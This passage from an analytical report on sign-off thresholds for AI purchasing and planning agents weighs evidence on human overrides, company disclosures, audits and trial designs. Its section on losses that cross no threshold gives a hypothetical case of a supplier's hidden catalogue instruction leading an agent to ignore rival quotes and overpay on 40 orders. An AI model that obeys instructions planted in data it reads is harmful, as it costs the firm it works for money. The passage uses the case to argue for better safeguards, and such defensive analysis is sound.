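*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports on a trial at an American chain that sells replacement car parts. Software flagged poorly selling products for removal, and the company's buyers could override the flags. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, the buyers rejected more than half of them. For 12 months the company followed the buyers' decisions in randomly chosen stores and ignored them in the rest. The trial covered more than 30,000 products, and the overrides lowered profit by 5.77%.

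Another study of a car-parts retailer counted good and bad overrides separately. Choi, Forker and colleagues describe it in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*. In one product category, managers overrode 48% of the software's stocking recommendations. In 38% of all decisions they probably shouldn't have overridden the software, and in about 10% they accepted a recommendation they could have improved. They therefore corrected about half of the poor recommendations but also changed nearly half of the sound ones.

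Suppose a factory's buyers had the same results when reviewing the agent's orders, catching 50% of wrong ones and blocking 47% of sound ones. With the other figures from the earlier $60,000 example unchanged, a review would pay for itself only if the chance of error were above 17%, up from 3.5%.

Manufacturers' forecasters did somewhat better. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 demand forecasts from a retailer and three manufacturers, which made medicines, food and cleaning products. Software produced each forecast and staff could then adjust it. The manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts. According to Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, this reduced their average error by only 3.6 percentage points, because good and bad adjustments largely cancelled out. An earlier version of the study, *Producing more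 efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives the details:

| Manufacturers' adjustments | Average error before | Average error after | Small adjustments in the right direction | Large adjustments in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward | 29.1% | 39.6% | 55% | 74% |
| Downward | 46.9% | 26.6% | 63% | 79% |

Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism for the poor upward adjustments, since forecasters tended to share their sales colleagues' enthusiasm for a coming promotion. They think large adjustments did better because people risk a big change only when they have good information. Small adjustments were mostly a waste of time, and forecasters seemed to make some of them just to show they were doing their job. A buyer who trims the agent's order from 2,100 bearings to 2,000 may be doing so for the same reason.

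The car-parts buyers were also too optimistic, since they kept products that the software expected to sell badly. But people can also stock too little under pressure from others. In the study by Choi and colleagues, 37% of the overrides for independently owned stores reduced the stock, compared with 7% for company-owned stores. The managers gave way to independent owners who wanted to save cash, even when the product would probably have sold.

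Upward adjustments at the retailer in the forecasting study doubled the average error, from 32% to 65%. But staff were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, which is more than the most likely demand, so a company could easily misjudge them by this measure. A factory would likewise misjudge its buyers if it counted every bearing left over at the end of the month as their error.

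### High stakes

Under impact limits, people review the cases with the most money at stake. A later trial at a spare-parts chain suggests that people add more value in such cases. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants adjust the sales forecasts that an inventory algorithm used, and profit was 4.92% higher than with the algorithm alone.

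In Kesavan and colleagues' web appendix, which covers 17,476 products and 24 merchants, about 97% of the gain came from adjusting the fifth of products that had earned the most gross profit the year before. Adjusting some of the low earners reduced profit.

High-earning products would dominate the total even if merchants treated every product alike, but the merchants also improved those forecasts more. Their adjustments reduced the average squared error by 29% for the top half of products and brought no clear improvement for the bottom half. Among established products, they changed about 80% of forecasts in both halves, so they weren't simply leaving the low earners alone, and they probably thought harder about the high earners.

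If buyers behave the same way, asking them to review cheap orders could waste time and make those orders worse. The evidence for impact limits is indirect, though, because the study ranked products by what they earned rather than by what a mistake could cost. For example, a $2 seal earns almost nothing but can ruin a pump.

### Thin history

The precedent trigger sends cases with little history to people. In the first car-parts trial, overrides raised profit by more than 23% for products new to the market but lowered it overall because the vast majority of parts were older. In the later trial, merchants reduced the squared forecast error for new products by 61% and left it almost unchanged for established ones. The metals retailer's salespeople also did best on unusual quotes.

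Kesavan and Kushwaha think the buyers did well on new parts because they had information the software lacked. While a car is under warranty, dealers repair it with parts they buy directly from the manufacturers. The retailer therefore has few sales records for a new part, but the manufacturers already know how well it is selling, and the buyers talk to them regularly.

Choi and colleagues likewise found that managers improved decisions when sales history was short or demand was volatile. AICPA & CIMA, the accountancy body that commissioned the study, reports in its summary, *AI or human decisions* (2024), that good overrides depended on local information, such as what store owners knew. Sales managers and other generalists did better than staff whose main job was planning inventory. Seniority and years of service made no difference.

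One experiment found the opposite. Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, studied 1,888 products that a consumer-goods manufacturer sold through a Chinese online retailer. They randomly chose which products the software would forecast alone. For the rest, 15 experienced forecasters worked with the software at two of its six steps or at all six. The table gives the average forecast error, and "new" products are those that had been on sale for less than six months.

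| Products and forecast period | Software alone | People at two steps | People at all six steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, 2 weeks ahead | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| New, 13 weeks ahead | 1.05 | 0.92 | 2.23 |
| Established, 2 weeks ahead | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| Established, 13 weeks ahead | 1.59 | 1.35 | 0.78 |

Involving people at every step more than doubled the forecast error for new products but halved it for long-range forecasts of established products. Involving people at two steps made no clear difference for new products. All the figures come from the last week of the experiment, in April 2020. The pandemic had disrupted demand by then, so experience may have been an unusually poor guide.

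The results are compatible if people help only when they know something the software doesn't. The car-parts buyers had contacts at the manufacturers and chose which flags to reject. The experiment assigned products to the consumer-goods forecasters, whether or not they had heard anything useful about them. A precedent trigger should therefore send a request to someone who can find out more about that case. For a substitute bearing, this might be the engineer who can phone its maker, even if a more senior buyer is free.

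### Correcting the facts instead of the decision

The two car-parts trials may have had opposite overall results because the staff had different powers. In the first, they could reject the software's decision. In the second, they corrected a forecast, and the algorithm then calculated how much stock each store should hold. The trials differed in other ways too, so this is only a possible explanation. But Van Hove (2024), in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, cites research by Brau and colleagues that is consistent with it. Building planners' judgement into the model worked better than letting them adjust its output, both in the laboratory and in most field tests.

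Kesavan and colleagues also explain how a well-informed person can still make a forecast worse. Let ε be the error in the software's forecast and η the amount a person adds to it. The variance of the new error, a measure of its spread, is:

var(ε) + var(η) + 2cov(ε, η)

The second term is the extra variation that the person introduces. The covariance in the third term is negative when people tend to adjust against the software's errors, for example by lowering forecasts that are too high. The adjustments reduce the variance only if:

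cov(ε, η) < −½ var(η)

In the trial, var(η) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the adjustments reduced the variance by about 1,770 (2,361 − 2 × 2,065 = −1,769). If the covariance had been half as strong, the adjustments would have increased the variance by about 300, even though the merchants would still have adjusted in the right direction on average.

A sign-off screen with only "approve" and "refuse" buttons gives a buyer no way to tell the agent a relevant fact, such as that the second supplier will close for two weeks in August. It would be better for the buyer to enter the closing dates, let the agent recalculate the order, and check the result than to change the order from 2,100 bearings to a round 4,000, which would be a guess.

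### Predicting which overrides will help

Software can sometimes identify bad overrides in advance. At Zalando, a large European online fashion retailer, software sets most prices and managers can lower them further. Managers follow fashion trends that the software may miss, but each discount they set applies in every country, even where demand differs. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which Zalando blocked managers' discounts on randomly chosen groups of products. Three of the four researchers worked for the company.

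The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products in 12 countries. It included only the less promising half of the managers' discounts. Software had identified these by comparing the expected profit margin at the manager's price with the expected margin at the software's price. Blocking these discounts raised prices by 30%, reduced revenue by 60% and raised profit by 237%. The profit figure is hard to interpret because some of the products would otherwise have made a loss.

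The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time Zalando blocked both good and bad discounts. Among products with a manager's discount, blocking reduced revenue by 38% and had no clear effect on profit. However, blocking the more promising half of the discounts reduced profit. Blocking the other half seemed to increase it, though this could have been chance. Managers sometimes discount a product to clear excess stock, and a two-week experiment could miss much of the benefit of doing so.

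A factory could test its reviewers' changes in the same way. If a buyer doubles an order and the software predicts a loss, it could prompt the buyer for a reason before going ahead. It should not block the change as Zalando did, because the buyer would then lose the final say over an order that needed a person's approval.

### People and AI compared with either alone

Research outside supply chains also suggests that adding a person often makes decisions worse. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23.

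When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one study. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%. People who are good at a task may be better at judging when to trust the AI.

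The buyer may find the agent's hard cases even harder, which is another reason to prefer learning-to-defer over a plain probability cut-off. Showing the buyer the agent's confidence figure may not help much, since neither confidence figures nor explanations made a significant difference in the experiments.

In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which resembles sign-off. But with a threshold, people review only selected cases, and an AI that outperforms people on average may do worse than they do on those cases. Only three of the experiments divided the work between people and AI in advance. The combination did slightly better in those three, but that is too few experiments to rule out chance.

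### Choosing to override and being asked

In most of the field studies, people chose when to step in. Zalando's managers, for example, picked products whose prices they thought they could improve. A threshold selects the cases instead, so a buyer may receive an order they know nothing special about. The buyer can approve it unchanged, but Fildes and Goodwin's account of needless small adjustments suggests that some people will feel obliged to change something. A plant should make it acceptable to answer "I have nothing to add", and record that answer separately from an approval based on a check.

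People also differ in how well they override. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of American bail decisions by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. An average across all of a plant's buyers could therefore hide one whose overrides improve on the agent's decisions.

Some of the older software was also easy to improve on. At the retailer in the forecasting study, repeating the previous week's sales was more accurate on average than the software's forecast. In an introduction to a journal issue on judgement in forecasting, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues note that earlier research often looked at adjustments to simple linear models. None of the field studies describes a planning agent built on a language model. Such an agent might forecast better, but it might also make mistakes that a forecasting program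 can't, such as ordering the wrong part. An experienced buyer might notice these easily.

The retail setting also matters, because a shop that wrongly drops a product loses that product's sales, while a factory that runs out of one bearing can lose a whole line's output. Reviews in a factory can therefore be worthwhile even if buyers improve fewer orders. But a change that looks sensible for one order can disrupt a production schedule the buyer hasn't seen.

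A plant can get its own evidence by copying the car-parts trial. For orders just above the threshold, where mistakes cost little, it could record the buyer's decision and then follow the agent's original proposal in a random half of cases. After a few months, it could compare the costs of the two halves. The plant would need the purchasing manager's agreement to suspend the sign-off rule for these orders, and it would have to exclude any reserved decision.

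### If the agents keep improving

A likely objection is that the human advantage will shrink as models improve. Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer* describes this happening in chess, where teams of people and computers once beat computers playing alone. It cites Tyler Cowen's view that a machine typically adds little at first, then benefits from human help, then needs only occasional guidance, and finally is best left alone. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed suggest that human involvement does harm by the last stage.

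The same thing can happen with purchase orders. In the $60,000 example with an 80% catch rate, reviewing an order with a 5% chance of error saves $725 on average. If a better agent cuts that chance to 1%, the same review loses $1,215 on average. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to spot, which would lower the catch rate.

This is a good reason to raise thresholds as an agent improves, which the expected-loss rule does automatically, but a weaker reason to abolish them. An action that could cost $10 million justifies a review even when an error is very unlikely, and plants will probably give better agents new kinds of work in which they have no track record.

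People seem to intervene less as software improves. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that had switched to AI forecasting. Its planners made smaller adjustments as the forecasts got better, but they reacted more strongly to poor performance from a system labelled "AI" than from a traditional one. One conspicuous mistake by an agent could therefore lead buyers to refuse sound orders for some time.

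A person who is less accurate than the agent can still be useful if the two make different mistakes. Choudhary, Marchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Ensembles*, argue that combining human and AI judgements can help even when neither is clearly more accurate. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups beat both doctors and AI systems because their errors tended to cancel out. For its largest orders, a plant could keep the buyer's judgement independent by asking the buyer to write down a supplier and quantity before seeing the agent's choice.

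#### Accountability and local knowledge

Sign-off also makes someone answerable for the decision, but this doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. *(When) Does Human Intervention in Predictive Analytics Judgments Help Or Hurt?*, a conference paper from the project by Choi and colleagues, found that analysts who were accountable for outcomes tended to go along with the views of the people evaluating them, and their judgement suffered. A company can also hold someone accountable without asking them to approve each order, by making the manager who set the agent's limits answer for what it does within them. Accountability is therefore a better argument for sign-off where the law requires a person's approval, or where the reviewer can refuse without being punished for a late delivery.

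Local knowledge is a more convincing reason to keep people involved, because it seems to explain why the car-parts buyers did well on new products. Some of this advantage will also shrink, because an agent built on a language model can read supplier emails and shift notes, which older forecasting software couldn't use. But the agent can't use what a supplier tells a buyer in conversation unless somebody writes it down.

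A plant can find out how much of this knowledge its agent still lacks by recording why reviewers make each change. If most of the useful changes rely on emails, the plant can give the agent access to those emails and raise the threshold. If they rely on phone calls to suppliers and visits to the shop floor, the plant should keep the reviews and make sure reviewers still have time for those calls and visits.

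## What is known from agents in use

A sign-off threshold works if it prevents more harm than its reviews, delays and blocked orders cause. To judge this, a plant has to know how many harmful actions its agent executes, including those no reviewer saw.

### What the escalation rate leaves out

Suppose a planning agent makes 10,000 decisions a month, and 100 of them are harmful. The threshold sends 500 decisions to reviewers, including 60 of the harmful ones:

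| | Harmful | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to a reviewer | 60 | 440 | 500 |
| Executed without review | 40 | 9,460 | 9,500 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The 440 sound decisions that went to reviewers are false escalations, and the 40 harmful ones that didn't are missed escalations. If reviewers stop 70% of the harmful decisions they see, they stop 42 and approve 18. The agent therefore executes 58 harmful decisions a month.

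This threshold is much better than choosing at random, since 500 random decisions would include only about five harmful ones. At $1,200 per review, as in Beneke's story, the plant pays $600,000 a month, or about $14,300 for each harmful decision it stops. The reviews save money if the average harmful decision costs $60,000, but lose money if it costs $5,000.

The plant would also gain more from a better threshold than from better reviewers. Perfect reviewers would stop 18 more harmful decisions a month, while a threshold that flagged every harmful decision would let the current reviewers stop 28 more. But a plant that doesn't know about the 40 missed escalations will probably spend its money on the reviewers.

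The 5% escalation rate would be the same whether the 500 decisions included all of the harmful ones or none of them. The rate can even fall as results get worse, so a manager who watches only this number could conclude that the agent needs less help when it needs more. Shaikh simulated an agent that hands difficult questions to a stronger model, then added misleading cases in which the agent looked confident but was wrong. When these made up 30% of cases, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%.

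To find missed escalations, someone has to examine decisions that crossed no threshold. Only 0.42% of those 9,500 decisions are harmful, so even if the auditor recognised every harmful one, a random audit of 700 would find three on average and none about 5% of the time. An audit of 100 would find none about two times in three.

Complaints and defect records are a poor substitute for an audit. The master's thesis *Agentic AI for Supply Chain Resilience* (Pogna, 2026) describes a company whose staff often left defect reports incomplete because reporting took extra steps and they had too little time. As a result, the company underestimated its waste and had misleading information about its suppliers. If an agent had bought from the wrong supplier there, the incomplete records could have made its performance look better than it was.

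### What companies disclose

Companies disclose much more about what their agents can do than about when a person must approve an action. Most of the information comes from the companies themselves or from firms that sell related services.

The account of the computer maker Lenovo comes from *Building the Intelligent Supply Chain*, by Handfield and Fiedler, and Fiedler runs Lenovo's supply chain. The American freight company C.H. Robinson (2026) publishes its own figures. The claims about Bosch come from *Factory 2030 runs on more than code*, by Jung (2025), who heads a Bosch business that develops factory software. The Innovator's *How Corporates Are Maximizing AI's Potential* summarises a World Economic Forum paper that covers Allied Systems, which uses agents on its production lines.

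| Company | What the agent does | What people do | Claimed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo | Decides whether to change a promised shipping date | Oversee decisions with significant financial or reputational consequences | 5% improvement in on-time delivery |
| C.H. Robinson | Handles 92% of shipments for customers whose logistics it manages, from order to carrier payment | Set pricing strategy and give feedback on quotes | 7% improvement in on-time pickups |
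| Bosch | Reshuffles shifts and reassigns workers | Take over when the agent's confidence is low | About €1 million saved per plant a year |
| Allied Systems | Adjusts the settings of production lines | Give feedback and approval in real time | 10% improvement in equipment efficiency |

None of these results measures the effect of a threshold. Lenovo's deliveries may have improved because the company standardised its data and rebuilt its software from 2017 to 2022. Jung describes both agents that reassign workers and agents that present options and leave operators in control, so it is hard to tell which changes at Bosch wait for approval.

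#### Lenovo

Lenovo's planners used to postpone shipping dates as a precaution, even when the company would have met the original date. Software in its iChain platform learned from past changes which ones had been necessary. Fiedler says AI now decides whether to move the date. If it wrongly keeps a date, the order arrives late, so Lenovo could count these errors by comparing the dates with actual shipments.

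According to Handfield and Fiedler, Lenovo's system can replace a scarce component in a product's parts list with an available one and send the change directly to the manufacturing system. They don't say whether an engineer approves the substitution first. Substituting parts is riskier than delivering one customer's computer late, because an unsuitable component could end up in thousands of computers before anyone notices.

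Lenovo is more cautious about purchasing. It is exploring agents that negotiate with suppliers of standard parts such as memory, and Fiedler isn't sure they will do everything the company wants. The Innovator reports a 30% improvement in shipment accuracy. It also notes that Lenovo now sells iChain to other companies, which gives Lenovo a commercial interest in the system's reputation.

#### C.H. Robinson

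C.H. Robinson's 92% is like an escalation rate, because it counts the shipments that the software handled but not how many it handled badly. The company also uses "human in the loop" in an unusual sense. Its slides from May 2026 describe an agent that emails price quotes to customers by itself. The "human in the loop" is the account team, which reviews quotes after they are sent and gives feedback to improve later ones, even though a quote can commit the company to a price.

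Speed may justify sending quotes without review. The company's chief executive told Fortune (2026) that employees took up to 20 minutes per quote and handled only 60% of requests, whereas the agent answers every request in about 30 seconds. Without the agent, the other 40% would apparently have received no quote.

C.H. Robinson seems to let its customers decide on larger changes. In FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson's next AI step*, an executive describes newer software that might detect three small shipments going to the same place each week and suggest combining them into one truckload. The customer may have good reasons to refuse, such as a lack of storage space.

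C.H. Robinson compared shipments with and without AI from January 2024 to January 2026. It found that shipments whose orders and appointments AI had handled reached the market 11% faster and were picked up on time more often. But if employees took the difficult shipments, the AI's shipments would have done better even if the AI made no difference.

Such claims can become stronger as others repeat them. C.H. Robinson says that its agents contributed to a 30% rise in productivity since 2023. *The Agentic Supply Chain*, by the consultancy Deloitte, describes the same agents as "producing a documented 30 percent productivity increase". Deloitte also reports that the retailer Walmart uses autonomous agents for inventory, logistics and negotiations with suppliers. It cites Walmart's 5% growth in revenue and 2.6% growth in inventory as evidence of success, but higher prices could also have made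 revenue grow faster than inventory.

#### Agents that check purchases

Some purchasing agents add a check instead of removing one. According to Inbound Logistics (2026), the medicine maker GSK uses agents to examine supplier quotes that its employees upload. One agent compares prices and the supplier's history, and can start a competitive bidding round. If only one supplier is available, another agent tries to negotiate better payment terms or faster delivery. The agents cover purchases below a threshold, which GSK's buyers had no time to work on, so even agents that miss many savings could be an improvement.

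Pactum's *1 Million Requisition Checks* (2026) reports that the company's agent has checked more than a million purchase requests since March 2026. Pactum, which sells the agent, claims 80% less rework from requests that staff send back. That could mean the requests have improved, or that the agent passes faulty ones that staff would have sent back.

### Limits in print

No manufacturer seems to have published the amount above which its planning agent needs sign-off. Manufacturers have a reason to keep it private, because a supplier who knew the limit could price an offer just below it.

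The published limits are for human buyers or hypothetical agents. UC Davis' *Automatic Purchase Order (APO) Limit* lets staff spend up to $9,999.99 on a purchasing card by default. Orders from the university's online catalogue have no limit, because it has already negotiated with those suppliers. A factory could apply similar rules to its agent, but it would still need to limit quantities, because the agent could order more than the factory needs even at a good price.

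In an example in *Think Before You Act* (2026), a $45,000 order exceeds a $10,000 limit and is held until a manager approves it. *SARC* (2026), a design for controlling agents, sets the limit at €50,000 and refuses the order if nobody answers within ten minutes. If a buyer needed 20 minutes to judge each order, every order above the limit would be refused.

People who work in supply chains may want much stricter limits than the companies in the table use. In a focus group for Pogna's thesis, three practitioners agreed that agents could read company data and make proposals. They would not let an agent change a production schedule or delivery route, spend money, or contact outsiders without a person's approval, however confident the agent was. Lenovo's shipping-date software and C.H. Robinson's quoting agent would probably break these rules.

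Pogna also describes a working agent that is closer to the practitioners' view. It reads reports of defective goods, works out which supplier is responsible, gathers the photographs and drafts a claim. It sends a case to a person when the information is incomplete or its confidence is too low. The agent replaced fixed rules that had become hard to maintain because each new supplier or unusual case needed another. Pogna gives no figures for how often the claims were right.

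### Losses that cross no threshold

Knight Capital's runaway trading and the overspent computing budgets that Khan collected show how quickly automated spending can get out of control, but neither involved a factory's purchases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a hypothetical example that does. A manufacturer lets an agent reorder supplies for up to 50,000 rupees (about $550) per order. One supplier hides an instruction in its online catalogue to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent follows the instruction and places 40 orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review.

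The company could lose up to about 333,000 rupees this way without any escalation. A limit on total orders from one supplier would have stopped the agent sooner. A precedent trigger that compared each price with earlier ones, or flagged when a regular supplier disappeared from the quotes, might also have stopped it sooner.

Real losses like this could easily stay out of the public record. A company's accounts would show only that it had paid high prices, which it might blame on the market. Even a company that discovered the cause would have little reason to publicise it.

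### A spending cap in the Beer Game

No published trial seems to have varied a human sign-off limit for planning agents and measured the result. Mohammadi's simulation came close by varying the size of a company-wide spending account. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) tested a spending cap without human reviewers.

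The study used the Beer Game, a classic business-school exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next company up the chain. Shipments typically take two weeks, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Each player pays for unsold stock and for late orders. When demand rises a little, players often order too much, and the swings in orders grow larger towards the factory.

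Language models played all four roles for 25 simulated weeks, and Long and colleagues ran each version 30 times. In one version, software capped the agents' total spending at twice total customer demand. The table shows costs for the best-performing model, Qwen-3 4B:

| Version | Average cost | Highest cost in 30 games |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| Spending cap | About 1,240 | About 1,570 |
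| Extra training, no cap | 952 | 1,353 |

The cap cut the average cost by 22% and the highest cost by 45%. It worked because it stopped an agent that had run out of stock from placing an enormous order. This is some evidence that a limit can help even if nobody makes a good decision about the orders it stops. The cap also helped an agent that was already doing well, since the uncapped model's average cost was 77% below that of student teams.

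The size of the benefit is uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper reports that a budget limit cut average cost by only 3% for the same model and by 25% to 41% for three others. The cap also depended on total customer demand, which a real plant can't know in advance. Long and colleagues warn that a loose cap gives little protection, while a tight one can stop an agent from responding to a real surge in demand.

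Asking the agent the same question several times is unlikely to replace a limit. When Long and colleagues had the model answer 10 or 100 times and took the most common answer, its orders varied just as much between games. Training worked better, but only when the model learned from costs across the whole chain. Agents that each learned from their own costs did worse than untrained ones.

Other studies test the agent without the threshold. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) leaves out approval rules and human sign-off to examine how well agents bargain by themselves. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) varies the instructions of shopping agents across five levels, from cautious to permissive, and compares their choices with what people would allow. The agents were only partly and unevenly cautious about buying on weak evidence. People became more careful when a product was scarce and the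 evidence for it was weak, which is when a seller's pressure to buy quickly is most likely to mislead an agent. These results help a plant decide what its software should check, but not where to set a limit.

### Running the agent without execution

A plant can test an agent before giving it any authority. For a few months, the agent receives the same data as the planners and records what it would do, but executes nothing. The planners should decide without seeing the agent's proposals, so that the agent doesn't influence them.

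The plant can then test many thresholds on the same records. It could calculate how many proposals a limit of $10,000, $20,000 or $40,000 would have held for sign-off, and how many harmful ones each would have let through. To identify the harmful proposals, experienced staff would need to examine the cases where the agent and planner disagreed and a sample where they agreed, since both can be wrong.

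This kind of test can't show how the agent's decision would have turned out when the planner made a different one. If the agent would have borrowed bearings from the sister plant but the planner bought them, nobody learns whether the borrowed bearings would have arrived on time. The test also can't show how the agent's errors would build up, because the agent starts each day with the stock that the planners' decisions produced. In the Beer Game, small differences between the agents' orders grew from week to week and from the retailer to the factory, even when customer demand never changed. The plant should also run the agent through several months of simulated orders, with each decision affecting the next.

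### Planting errors and auditing decisions

Planted errors can test both the reviewers and the sign-off threshold. To test the threshold, a factory would give a copy of the agent faulty data, such as a duplicated customer order, an outdated delivery date or a catalogue with a hidden instruction, and count how many of the resulting bad proposals the threshold flagged. If the threshold flags about 60% of bad proposals, the factory needs roughly 90 of them to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points. Hsu and colleagues recommend repeating such tests, because an agent may respond differently each time it gets the same task. They also suggest including system failures and late answers from the people who take over.

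A factory can estimate how many bad proposals get stopped by multiplying the share its threshold flags by the share reviewers catch when wrong orders are deliberately added to their queue. If the threshold flags 60% of bad proposals and reviewers stop 70% of those, 42% are stopped. This estimate covers only the mistakes somebody thought to include in the test, so the factory also needs to audit real decisions.

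At 20 minutes each, 700 audits would take 233 hours, compared with 167 hours for the 500 ordinary reviews. A plant could spread the audits over a year, at about 58 a month, provided the agent and the threshold stayed the same. The result would still be imprecise. If 3 of the 700 audited decisions were harmful, the actual number of missed escalations could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 120 a month.

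The plant can find more harmful decisions with the same number of audits by auditing more of the decisions that came close to the threshold. Suppose 30 of the 40 harmful decisions are among the 1,500 nearest to it. If the plant audits 500 of those and 200 of the other 8,000, it will find about ten harmful decisions instead of three. To estimate the total, it should count each one found near the threshold as three and each one found elsewhere as 40. It should still audit some decisions far from the threshold, because they include the mistakes that the threshold is least able to detect.

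An auditor should examine each decision after the parts have arrived, when more is known about how it turned out, rather than just repeat the ordinary review. An auditor who missed 30% of harmful decisions, as the reviewers do, would find two in the random sample instead of three.

### Varying the limit at random

Audits and tests with planted errors show how many bad decisions a threshold stops, but not whether a different limit would save money. To find out, a company could randomly select half of its agent's orders between $20,000 and $40,000 for sign-off and let the agent execute the other half without it. The company would then compare the two groups' total costs, including review time, late parts, unnecessary stock and stopped production lines.

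If 1% of orders are harmful without review and reviewers stop 70% of those, the share falls to 0.3%. A trial comparing reviewed and unreviewed orders would need about 2,000 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. One plant contributing 100 orders a month would take more than three years to complete the trial, but ten plants of that size could finish in about four months.

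The company could instead give some plants a $20,000 limit and others a $40,000 limit. This would also show whether buyers review more carefully when they have fewer requests. A trial within one plant can't show this, because the same buyers review all the orders. But plants differ in many ways, so each plant should switch between the two limits every few weeks, in random order. Plants that supply each other should switch together, because a large order at one can cause a shortage at another.

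In either trial, the company should exclude reserved decisions and any order whose worst plausible loss it couldn't afford, and keep the limit out of the agent's instructions. *SARC* recommends recording an owner, a start date and a history of changes for every threshold, which would let the company match each order to the limit that applied at the time. The company should also record the agent's version. Hsu and colleagues treat a model change that could alter the agent's behaviour as a reason to discard earlier test results, so a company that replaces its model every few months has to finish its trial before the next replacement or start again.
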